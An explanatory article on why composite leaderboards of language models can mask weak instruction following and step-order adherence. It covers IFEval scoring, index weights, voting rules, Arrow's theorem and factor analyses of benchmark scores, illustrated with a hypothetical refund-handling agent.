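# Why general capability rankings of language models can hide weaknesses in following instructions and procedures

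## General capability rankings, instruction following and procedural adherence

A general capability ranking orders language models by one score that combines results from many tests. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and AI agents, which also take actions such as issuing a payment through a company's software. Buyers use rankings to shortlist models, and journalists use them to report which company is ahead. A high position does not guarantee that a model will follow a particular user's instructions. A model that solves graduate-level physics problems may still exceed a word limit, or issue a refund before checking whether the shop owes it.

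### From benchmark to ranking

Rankings are based on benchmarks. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition of a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric that a research community shares as a basis for comparing methods. In the simplest case, the dataset is a list of questions with known answers, and the metric is the share of questions a model answers correctly, which is the model's score.

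A composite score combines the scores from several benchmarks into one number, usually a weighted average. Publishers then rank models by this number. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a widely quoted example, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1, current in November 2026, combines nine benchmarks in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category makes up a quarter of the total. The weights vary within a category. A benchmark of multi-week office projects counts for 15% of the index, and one of workflows across business applications counts for 5%.

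Sebastian Raschka's gallery of model profiles lists Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, at 26.0 overall. It also lists scores for four dimensions, or kinds of performance that an evaluator reports separately: 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. The mean of those four scores is 26.05. A reader who sees only the overall score cannot tell that the model scored about three times as high in knowledge work as in science, and another model could get the same overall score with those two figures swapped.

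Some rankings are based on votes instead. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, distinguish leaderboards that run models on fixed test sets from arenas, where people compare different models' outputs and vote for the one they prefer. Arenas convert these votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Gaps between the top models can be small. In March 2026, Anthropic led one such arena with 1,503 points and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481 (Stanford HAI, 2026). Under the usual Elo formula, a 22-point gap means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time.

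Much of the appeal of a single score is that it makes very different models easy to compare. In August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) used index scores to place Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), one point behind a model with 1.7 trillion. The news article *GLM-5 Scales Up* put a model's index score in its headline.

Evidence on buyers comes mostly from interviews. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. Even technical staff struggled to relate a benchmark score to their own use of a model. Interviewees also said that raw scores would incline them to pick the highest-scoring model over others that might work as well in practice. For the 19 practitioners in the study by Hardy and colleagues,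 a low score could rule a model out, but a high score was not enough to settle the choice. The eight computer scientists whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed distrusted rankings but still used them as rough aids, though seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers. These samples are small, and none of the studies measured how often buyers choose a model because of its rank.

Artificial Analysis cautions that its index may not apply directly to every use case, and the index does not report instruction following separately. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of compliance with precise output requirements, because it no longer separated the leading models. Yet the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page in November was 83.3%, which leaves about one attempt in six wrong. A benchmark can stop being useful for ranking models long before they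 become dependable at what it measures. Related failures still lower some scores in the index. For instance, the benchmark of business workflows gives no credit for a task in which the model breaks a guardrail, but that benchmark has only 5% of the weight.

### One refund and four ways to get it wrong

Suppose an online shop uses a language model as an agent to handle refunds. A customer bought two mugs at 18 euros each, one of them arrived cracked, and the customer wants the money back for that one. The shop's policy has five steps:

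1. Check that the customer's email address matches the order.
2. Check that the parcel arrived no more than 30 days ago.
3. Record the reason for the refund in the order file.
4. Refund the price of the damaged item to the original card.
5. Send the customer a confirmation of at most 60 words that includes the refund reference.

A model can complete every step in the right order and still misinterpret the requirements. For example, it might make both checks, record the reason, refund 36 euros for the whole order because it misread what the refund should cover, and send a courteous 50-word message.

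A model can understand a request and still miss a constraint, which is one checkable requirement within an instruction. For example, it might refund the correct 18 euros but then write an 85-word confirmation that breaks the length limit.

The model can put the steps in the wrong order, issuing the refund before it looks up the delivery date. The parcel arrived nine days ago, so the refund was due, and the shop's records end up exactly as they would after a correct run. If the parcel had arrived 45 days ago, the same order of steps would result in a refund that the policy does not allow.

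The model can also skip a step, such as recording the reason for the refund. The customer still gets the money and a good message, and nobody notices the missing record until someone at the shop tries to find out why so many mugs arrive cracked.

The 36-euro refund and the 85-word message are failures of instruction following, which means doing what the prompt asks, including meeting every stated requirement on content, form and scope. The late date check and the missing record are failures of procedural adherence, which means carrying out all of a procedure's required steps in a permitted order, without taking any forbidden action. More than one order may be permitted. Here, steps 1 and 2 can be done in either order, but step 4 must come after both.

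The two abilities overlap whenever the procedure is itself part of the prompt. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) treat them together as "complex instruction following", which depends on correctly splitting up, ordering and integrating interdependent instructions. They also object that a single score for such tasks mixes distinct failures, so a low score gives little guidance on what to repair. This matters in the refund example because different failures need different safeguards. A program can count the words in a message and send it back for shortening, or block a payment until the order file contains a reason, but neither safeguard would catch a refund for the wrong number of mugs.

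The faults also require different evidence. An evaluator can find the excess words by reading the finished message, but needs a log of the agent's actions to see that the date check came late. Benchmarks built on standard operating procedures (SOPs), the written procedures that an organisation requires for recurring tasks, test for faults like the late check. Tests of constraints came earlier and are simpler to run.

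### How IFEval checks constraints

Human graders are slow and expensive, and a language model that grades other models makes its own errors. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, avoided both problems by testing only requirements that a short program can verify. This kind of test originated with their benchmark, IFEval, which includes instructions such as "Write at least 25 sentences" but excludes "Write with a funny tone" because readers disagree about what is funny.

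IFEval consists of 541 prompts that use 25 types of constraint, including limits on the number of words, sentences or paragraphs, required or forbidden keywords, a required language, a fixed closing phrase, all-lowercase text and no commas. The researchers attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base request such as "write an essay". They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

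A program checks whether the response meets each constraint in the prompt. Accuracy per prompt, often called prompt-level accuracy, is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. Accuracy per constraint, often called instruction-level accuracy, is the share of individual constraints met across all prompts.

A second choice is how literally to read the response. Strict scoring checks it as written. Loose scoring checks it again after removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. This gives eight versions, including the original, and a constraint counts as met if any of them passes. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a response that opens with "Sure, here is the answer:" and continues with correct JSON, a data format that software reads.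 This response fails strict scoring but passes loose scoring. A person would hardly mind the opening line, but software that expects pure JSON might reject the whole response.

The shop's confirmation message can serve for a worked example. Suppose the prompt sets three constraints: at most 40 words, no commas, and an ending with the exact phrase "Your refund is on its way." The model returns three lines:

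```
Here is the message for the customer:
We have refunded 18 euros for the cracked mug, and the money will reach your card within five days. The reference is R2093.
**Your refund is on its way.**
```

| | Strict scoring | Loose scoring |
|---|---|---|
| At most 40 words | Met (36 words) | Met |
| No commas | Broken (one comma) | Broken in all eight versions |
| Exact closing phrase | Broken (asterisks come last) | Met once the asterisks are gone |
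| Accuracy per constraint | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Accuracy per prompt | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

If the model had left out the comma, the response would have met two of the three constraints under strict scoring and all three under loose scoring. Its prompt-level score would have been 0 under strict scoring and 1 under loose scoring. Loose scoring can also be too generous. If the limit were 30 words instead of 40, this 36-word response would break it but still pass the loose check, because removing the first line leaves 29 words. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge such false positives and treat loose scoring as a complement to strict scoring.

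In the first published results, from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 satisfied 76.9% of prompts and 83.6% of constraints under strict scoring, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose scoring. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, satisfied 43.1% of prompts and 55.8% of constraints under strict scoring. *IndicIFEval* (2026), an adaptation for 14 Indic languages, also found higher accuracy per constraint than per prompt.

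An "IFEval score" with no further label is therefore ambiguous. The paper on thinking intervention reports strict accuracy per prompt, and *IndicIFEval* reports loose scores. Liquid AI averages all four figures in a model card (a developer's summary of a model) hosted by Ollama. In 2023, the choice of figure changed GPT-4's score by more than eight points.

IFEval covers only part of what can go wrong with the refund. Its programs would accept a confirmation that named the wrong amount if the length, punctuation and ending were right. Zhou and Shbita measured the extent of this problem with a dummy system that answered every prompt with "AAA". It scored 17.55, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model. IFEval also barely tests order. One of its 25 instruction types requires the model to repeat the request before answering it, but IFEval examines only text, so it cannot check an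 agent's actions or their order.

### How far models have saturated IFEval

Current models score close to the maximum on the test. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured OpenAI's GPT-5 at 95.9% in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. Small models now score about as high as large ones. LLM Reference, a site that tracks 151 models on the test, gives 96.8 as the best score and lists Liquid AI's LFM3, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, at 96.66 in November 2026. Buyers can no longer learn much about how models compare from scores in the nineties.

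A high IFEval score is also weak evidence of general ability. Liquid AI's LFM2.5, with 1.2 billion parameters, scores 86.23 on IFEval, but its model card advises against using it for programming or for tasks that need much knowledge. Models may score well partly because they are familiar with the test. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models have overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types, so they handle these well but do much worse on unfamiliar ones.

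Models can also fail when a prompt they handled correctly is changed slightly. Dong and colleagues created nine variants of each of the 541 prompts by rephrasing it, adding a harmless extra requirement, or changing a detail such as the word count. They counted a case as passed only if the model succeeded on the original and all nine variants. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on this stricter measure. Some drop was expected because the model had to succeed ten times instead of once. If GPT-5 had failed each version independently 4.1% of the time, it would have passed all ten in about 66% of cases, so its failures seem to cluster in particular cases. The change in ranking is more informative for someone choosing a model. Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th on the stricter measure, although only a few points separated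 the models in that part of the original ranking.

### When a high rank is not enough

The shop has to decide whether a model near the top of a general ranking will handle its refunds properly, and the acceptable error rate depends on the job. At 1,000 refunds a day, a model that omits the record in 2% of runs leaves 20 incomplete files daily. An accountant may find that intolerable, but it doesn't affect a person who uses the same model to suggest names for a new mug, because that task involves no records.

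Suppose a model's composite score is C = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where each s is a benchmark score and each w is its weight. Suppose also that a user cares about a dimension d, such as constraint compliance or step order, and needs a score of at least t on it. The question is when a model can rank near the top on C and still score below t on d.

A high C can be evidence about d in two ways. The composite may include a test of d with enough weight that a poor result lowers the model's rank. Or models that do well on the included benchmarks may also tend to do well on d, even though nobody tested it. If neither is true for the order of steps in a refund, the model's rank gives the shop no reason to expect it to check the date before issuing the payment.

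## How averages and rankings lose a narrow deficiency

### What a deficit costs

A weakness shows up in a composite score only if it lowers the score enough for someone to notice. The composite is again C = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, with weights that add up to 1. If two models have identical scores except on one benchmark, where the second model scores g points lower, their composites differ by w × g, where w is the weight of that benchmark. A 40-point deficit therefore lowers the composite by 8 points if the benchmark has a weight of 20%, but by only 2 points if it has a weight of 5%.

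The weaker model can also fully offset a 40-point deficit on one of five equally weighted benchmarks by scoring ten points higher on each of the other four. A rule that lets strength on one dimension make up for weakness on another is called compensatory. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, question whether good results on some tasks should offset poor results on others. For the online shop they should not, because a better physics score does not supply the missing reason in the order file.

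An invented case shows how easily the trade goes unnoticed:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Science | General knowledge | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 90 | 91 | 89 | 58 | 84.0 |
| Model B | 84 | 83 | 82 | 83 | 84 | 83.2 |

With equal weights A ranks first, although it trails B by 26 points on instruction following. To see how much weight would reverse the order, let w be the weight of instruction following and let the other four dimensions share the rest equally. On those four, A averages 90.5 and B averages 83. The composites are then:

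- A: 90.5(1 − w) + 58w = 90.5 − 32.5w
- B: 83(1 − w) + 84w = 83 + w

The two models tie when 33.5w = 7.5, so B overtakes A only when instruction following counts for more than about 22% of the score. At 20% A leads by 0.8 points, and at 25% B leads by 0.9. A publisher could defend either weight, and the choice determines which model ranks first.

The same calculation works for any pair of models. If A leads by an average of L points on the other benchmarks and trails by g points on the narrow one, B ranks higher when the narrow benchmark's weight, w, is greater than L / (L + g). At a weight of 20%, each point of A's average lead offsets four points of its deficit. At 5%, it offsets 19. A shop that needs a score of at least 80 on instruction following should reject A whatever the weights are, which is the reason for using thresholds.

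Other ways of averaging let high scores compensate less for a low one. The geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, penalises uneven results. Here it puts B ahead, 83.2 to 82.8. On real leaderboards the change may be smaller. Rofin and colleagues recalculated the rankings for GLUE, a suite of nine language-understanding datasets from 2018, and for its harder successor SuperGLUE. On each, the same seven systems ranked highest under the geometric mean and the ordinary one. Ranking models by their lowest score removes compensation and puts B far ahead, 82 to 58, but then a single benchmark that is faulty or irrelevant to the user can decide the order.

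### Where the weight goes in the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index on October 27, 2026. In November it released version 5.0.1, which regraded the results on one physics benchmark but kept the same weights. One of the index's nine evaluations contributes two scores. The last column below shows w × g for a deficit of 40 points.

| Evaluation | What it tests | Weight | Cost of a 40-point deficit |
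|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Multi-week office projects | 15% | 6 points |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business applications | 5% | 2 points |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | 2 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 6 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through a command line | 10% | 4 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% | 6 points |
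| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | 4 points |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual recall | 10% | 4 points |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoiding false answers | 5% | 2 points |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level exam questions | 10% | 4 points |
| IFBench (outside the index) | Precise output requirements | 0% | 0 points |

When version 5.0 came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Losing two points would have moved Opus 5.5 to second place. It would still have looked like one of the best models available, and a buyer could not have told from its overall score that it had fallen 40 points behind on one kind of work.

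In the launch results, the overall order was also a poor guide to individual evaluations. Opus 5.5 came first on three of the nine, and five other models led the other six. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best score on the business workflows, 78%, but only 50 overall. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67% and scored 46 overall. A company choosing a model for one of these jobs from the ranking alone would have started with the wrong candidates.

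IFBench is the only test in the table devoted entirely to instruction following. It covers 58 kinds of constraint, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. It entered the index with version 2.1 in August 2025, and version 4.1 dropped it about ten months later. Once the leading models score about the same on a test, removing it hardly changes their order, because it adds about the same amount to each model's composite score.

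Now that IFBench has been removed, however, scoring 40 points below rivals on it would not lower a new model's overall score, whereas under version 4.0 it would have. Artificial Analysis still runs the test on new models and publishes the results, so a careful buyer can find such a gap, but only by looking beyond the ranking.

### Whether the agentic tests fill the gap

Defenders of the index can reasonably reply that tests of agents also test instruction following, since an agent can hardly finish an office project or repair a program without following the instructions for it. Artificial Analysis labels six of the nine evaluations "Instruction Following", and those six make up 65% of the weight.

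Some of these evaluations are also strict. AutomationBench-AA gives a zero for breaking a guardrail, a condition that holds at the start of a workflow and must still hold at the end. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists similar rules for other evaluations. On FrontierCode 2.0, an attempt scores zero if it fails any "blocking" check or if a scanner finds that the agent looked up the solution. An answer on GDP.pdf counts only if it meets all of the task's criteria, of which there are about 13 on average, and the best model at launch achieved this in 33% of attempts. Both Terminal-Bench evaluations require an agent to pass every test for a task. These five evaluations account for half of the index's weight, so for half of the index a model cannot make up for certain failures by doing the rest of the same task well.

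A model that violates guardrails can still make up for the violations on other tasks. Suppose a model breaks a guardrail in one of every ten business workflows and would otherwise have completed those workflows perfectly. Its AutomationBench-AA score falls by 10 points and its index score by half a point. A firm that had put the model in charge of its customer accounts might consider a violation in one of every ten workflows a reason to switch it off.

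Partial credit hides further failures. If a model breaks no guardrails, it earns credit for the share of objectives it completes. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA, but the model completed every objective without a violation in only 41.6% of workflows. It earned an average of 46% of the credit on the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 32.1% of workflows in full. The two models were tied at 53 on the version of the index then in use, so their overall scores did not show the gap of more than nine points in fully completed workflows.

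A model's score also depends on what the grading program checks. AutomationBench-AA grades the state of the business applications after the agent has finished. If the shop's refund were one of its workflows, the model could lose credit for leaving the reason out of the order file, if the test's designers had listed that record as an objective. It would lose no credit for checking the date late whenever the refund was due anyway.

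Low scores are also a problem for the reply, because an agent that fails a Terminal-Bench task may have misread the request, or may have understood it but lacked the programming skill to carry it out. Conversely, a new model can gain points on FrontierCode by writing better programs while following instructions no better than its predecessor. The 65% therefore covers tasks that require instruction following, but no part of it measures instruction following separately. How much a buyer can still learn about instruction following from the index depends on how closely scores on different benchmarks correlate.

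### Counting wins instead of points

A weighted average also depends on how its publisher converts results to a common scale. AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 200 Elo points becomes 10 points on the evaluation and, at the official weight of 15%, 1.5 points on the index. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 3 points to the index at the same weight.

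Some researchers avoid such conversions by using social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. They treat each benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate. The vote uses only each benchmark's ranking of the models, so researchers don't have to decide how many Elo points equal one correct exam answer.

Two voting rules are common in this work. Mean win rate is the share of rival models that a model beats on a benchmark, averaged across benchmarks. Pairwise majority ranks model A above model B if A does better on more of the benchmarks.

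Both rules still rank A above B in the five-score example. A beats B on four of the five dimensions, so it wins by pairwise majority and has a mean win rate of 0.8 against B's 0.2. The size of A's deficit in instruction following doesn't affect either result. If its score there fell from 58 to 0, its average would drop to 72.4, well below B's, but A would still win four comparisons to one. Giving instruction following more weight doesn't help much either. It would need more than half of all the votes to put B ahead of A, compared with about 22% of the weight in the average.

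Rofin and colleagues offer eight voting rules, and some conceal weak results even more thoroughly. The plurality rule counts only first places, so a model that comes second on a task fares no better than one that comes last. The human baseline on the GLUE leaderboard rose by as many as 13 places when the researchers changed the rule. Plurality put it second because humans had the best results on several tasks. Another of the eight rules favours models that rarely come last, but it can also hide a weakness. It would favour A over B, because A comes last once and B four times.

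### How other entrants change the order

A model's position in a ranking by mean win rate can also depend on which other models are included. Suppose A beats B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. A's mean win rate is 0.67 and B's is 0.33. Now add models C and D, which both score below A and B on the first two tasks, and below B but above A on the third. A's mean win rate stays at 0.67, but B's rises to 0.78, so B now ranks above A.

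| Field | Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| A and B only | B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| With C and D | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| With C and D | B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.78 |

B is now ahead of A, although neither's scores have changed. B gained because it beats both newcomers on every task, while A loses to both on the third task. A still beats B on two of the three tasks, so the pairwise majority is unaffected.

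Adding C and D exposes A's weakness on the third task, which helps a user who cares about that task. But this works only because C and D are good at it. If they had been even worse at it than A, A would have stayed in front. And if every model in a field is bad at keeping steps in order, they divide the wins on that skill just as they would if they were all good at it, so a win rate cannot show that even the best of them is below the level a shop needs.

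*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this problem affected Stanford's HELM, a well-known leaderboard. (The paper also counts a model's tie with itself as a win, which changes the values above but not the order.) HELM's developers first chose mean win rate because their tests used different metrics, which are hard to average. In 2025 they used the mean score for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, because win rates depend on which models take part and can change too much when scores differ only slightly.

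Rofin and colleagues measured how often adding a model to a leaderboard changes the order of the models already on it. They started each leaderboard with two randomly chosen models, added the others one at a time, and repeated the experiment 50 times. They used the Borda count, which gives a model one point for every other model it outscores on each task and produces the same order as mean win rate when there are no ties. Additions changed the order about eight times per run on GLUE, which had 30 models, and about five times on SuperGLUE, which had 22. The order never changed under the ordinary average, because each model's average depends only on its own scores.

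### Arrow's theorem and its exceptions

Pairwise majority avoids this dependence for any two models, but it can fail to produce a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The voters are three metrics, which are accuracy, speed and output length. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Each model loses to one of the others by two votes to one, so none can take first place.

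The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that difficulties of this kind are unavoidable in general. Applied to benchmarks, Arrow's theorem concerns any rule that turns the rankings from two or more benchmarks into one overall ranking of three or more models. The rule has to work for every possible combination of rankings, and its result must not go round in a circle. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

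- If every benchmark places A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders those two models.
- No single benchmark always decides the overall order by itself.

Mean win rate violates the condition about A and B, as adding C and D showed. Pairwise majority meets all three conditions, but it sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking. The theorem doesn't cover weighted averages, because they use the size of the scores as well as their order. For the same reason, adding new models never changes the order of the existing ones, but the scores must be on a common scale.

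In actual benchmark results, Gordienko and colleagues found circular majorities in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but they searched many combinations of three metrics and chose metrics that tend to conflict, since an accurate model is often a slow one. When the voters were tasks instead of metrics, the study of rigging found a model that beat every other by pairwise majority on both of the suites it examined. Adding a model is a more common problem for rules based on ranks. In 44 of the 57 subjects, Gordienko and colleagues could reverse the order of two models by adding another. On the world history questions, adding Llama-2 dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5, even though Llama-2 was less accurate than every model already in the ranking.

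*Beyond Arrow* also identifies conditions under which pairwise majority works properly, all of which drop the requirement that a rule handle every possible combination of rankings. One condition is that the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that evaluators can arrange the models in a line so that each metric ranks one model first and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. For example, the line might run from the smallest model to the largest, with a model at one end ranked first on speed, a model at the other end first on accuracy, and one in the middle first on a third metric. Another condition, group separability, holds if every set of models can be split into two groups such that each metric ranks one whole group above the other, though the higher group may differ between metrics. A third condition restricts the distance between the rankings.

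Evaluators can check these conditions before they publish a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on MMLU. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. Evaluators can therefore sometimes avoid the problem Arrow's theorem describes, but they can't assume the conditions hold.

Even then, the online shop gains little. The conditions ensure that a ranking is consistent and that irrelevant models do not affect it. The five-score example has only two models, so the ranking cannot be circular and no third model can affect it. A still wins by four votes to one, even though it scores 58 points for instruction following.

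### What it takes to rig a leaderboard

The study of rigging examines how developers could exploit compensation. A developer who trains a model on a benchmark's questions can raise its score without making it more useful. The researchers asked how many tasks a developer would need to train on to bring a given model to the top of the ranking. They assumed the model would then get a perfect score on those tasks and that its other scores would stay the same.

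They calculated the answer for every model on two leaderboards, HELM's MMLU results (22 models and 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks). The figures below are for the median model.

| Rule | MMLU subjects needed | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
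| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under the mean, perfect scores in 16 subjects are enough to offset any weakness in the other 41. Mean win rate is much harder to exploit because a model that beats every rival on a task gets the same score whatever its margin. Gordienko and colleagues proved that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to exploit is NP-hard under mean win rate, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, since they solved the cases on both leaderboards with standard software.

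The assumptions favour the developer, because leaked questions may raise a score only partly and training on them can make a model worse at other tasks. So the figures are better for comparing the rules than for predicting how much a real developer would need to cheat. Developers whose models are already near the top also need to cheat less. On MMLU, 14% of the models could reach first place under the mean by cheating on five or fewer subjects, compared with 5% under mean win rate. These shares are very uncertain because there were only 22 models.

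Mean win rate's resistance to extreme scores is a drawback for a user worried about a narrow deficiency. A model that is already last on a task has no more wins to lose there, so its score could fall from just below the other models' scores to almost nothing without changing its place on the leaderboard. If the leaderboard averaged scores instead, the same fall would lower the model's composite by the task's weight times the number of points lost.

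## Why benchmark scores rise together, and what a general score leaves unexplained

A model that outperforms other models on one benchmark usually does so on most benchmarks, so a composite score can help predict even abilities it does not test. Researchers have borrowed methods from the study of human intelligence to measure how strong this tendency is and what it leaves unexplained.

### The case for a single score

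Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Eight benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, programming and general knowledge, had enough models in common to compare. All 28 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people's test scores in 1904 and attributed it to a single "general intelligence", or g. For language models, the general factor is a statistical variable that accounts for much of the shared variation in benchmark scores.

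When scores rise together this consistently, one number summarises them well. That number may also be more reliable than any single benchmark score, because errors specific to one benchmark, such as wrong answer keys, partly cancel out across many. If nobody has tested a model on a particular task, its general score may be the best available predictor of how well it will do.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the most developed score of this kind. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combined 41 benchmarks in June 2026. The index uses item response theory, which, as Epoch AI explains, comes from educational testing and allows examiners to compare students who sat different exams. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

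1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates these values from the known scores, so nobody has to choose the weights by hand, as the publisher of the Artificial Analysis index does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* adds that the index can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. This works as long as other models link the tests they took.

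*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the common scale to forecast capabilities, estimate how fast algorithms improve and look for sudden accelerations.

Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a ten-point gain need not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares these intervals to those of IQ, which also depend on modelling assumptions. The formula also gives little weight to any benchmark whose scores don't rise and fall with the rest. If scores on a test of step order hardly rose with general capability, the test's curve would be nearly flat, and a terrible result on it would barely lower a model's C.

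### How the two methods work

Principal component analysis and factor analysis both start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers usually standardise the scores first, by subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a score of 1 is one standard deviation above that average.

In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first. With ten standardised benchmarks, the first component would account for all the variance if they were perfectly correlated and a tenth if they were uncorrelated. With four uncorrelated benchmarks it would account for a quarter, so percentages from studies with different numbers of benchmarks are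 not directly comparable.

Factor analysis assumes that a few unobserved variables, called factors, each influence several benchmarks, and that every benchmark also has some variation of its own. With a single factor, a model's standardised score s on a benchmark is

s = λg + u

Here g is the model's score on the general factor, also standardised. The loading λ measures how closely the benchmark follows g, and the residual u is the part of the benchmark score that g does not explain. If u is uncorrelated with g, then λ is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor, and λ² is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains.

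Principal component analysis and factor analysis differ mainly in how they treat the residual, u. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that principal component analysis treats all variation as shared, including errors caused by one benchmark's odd phrasing or format. Factor analysis can assign such errors to u. But u also includes any lasting ability that only that benchmark measures, so a large residual may be noise or may reflect an ability that matters to a buyer.

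### How much one dimension explains

The strongest recent evidence for a single factor comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which applied factor analysis to Artificial Analysis' results for 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor was enough, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. The benchmarks' loadings on it ranged from 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

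IFBench, the instruction-following test, had a loading of 0.861 on the general factor, the sixth highest of the ten. Squaring this gives 0.74, so the general factor explained about 74% of the variation in IFBench scores and left about 26% unexplained. General capability is therefore a good guide to a model's IFBench score for a buyer who knows nothing else about the model.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a weaker pattern in a broader set of tests. It used principal component analysis on the data behind Epoch AI's index, which then covered 39 benchmarks. The first component accounted for about half the variance. The weights the article lists for it are all positive and fairly even, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test.

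A second component was borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to tests of agents, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights to some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Two models with the same general score could therefore differ consistently in ways that reflected their developers' priorities.

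Principal component analysis needs a complete table of scores, but many models had no scores on many of the benchmarks. Epoch AI kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, then filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. This assumes that a model will perform much as similar models do, so it may hide a model's unusual weaknesses and make the general component look stronger than it is.

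### Evidence for separate abilities

Other studies find several factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They excluded tasks that lacked results for many models, and then models that were missing results on three or more of the remaining tasks. Three factors fitted the data best, and they interpreted these as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, meaning prediction of the next piece of text (31%), and reasoning (17%).

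Instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor but at −0.50 with the language modelling factor. The sample was small and the statistical fit was poor. The three factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, which is compatible with a general factor that influences all of them.

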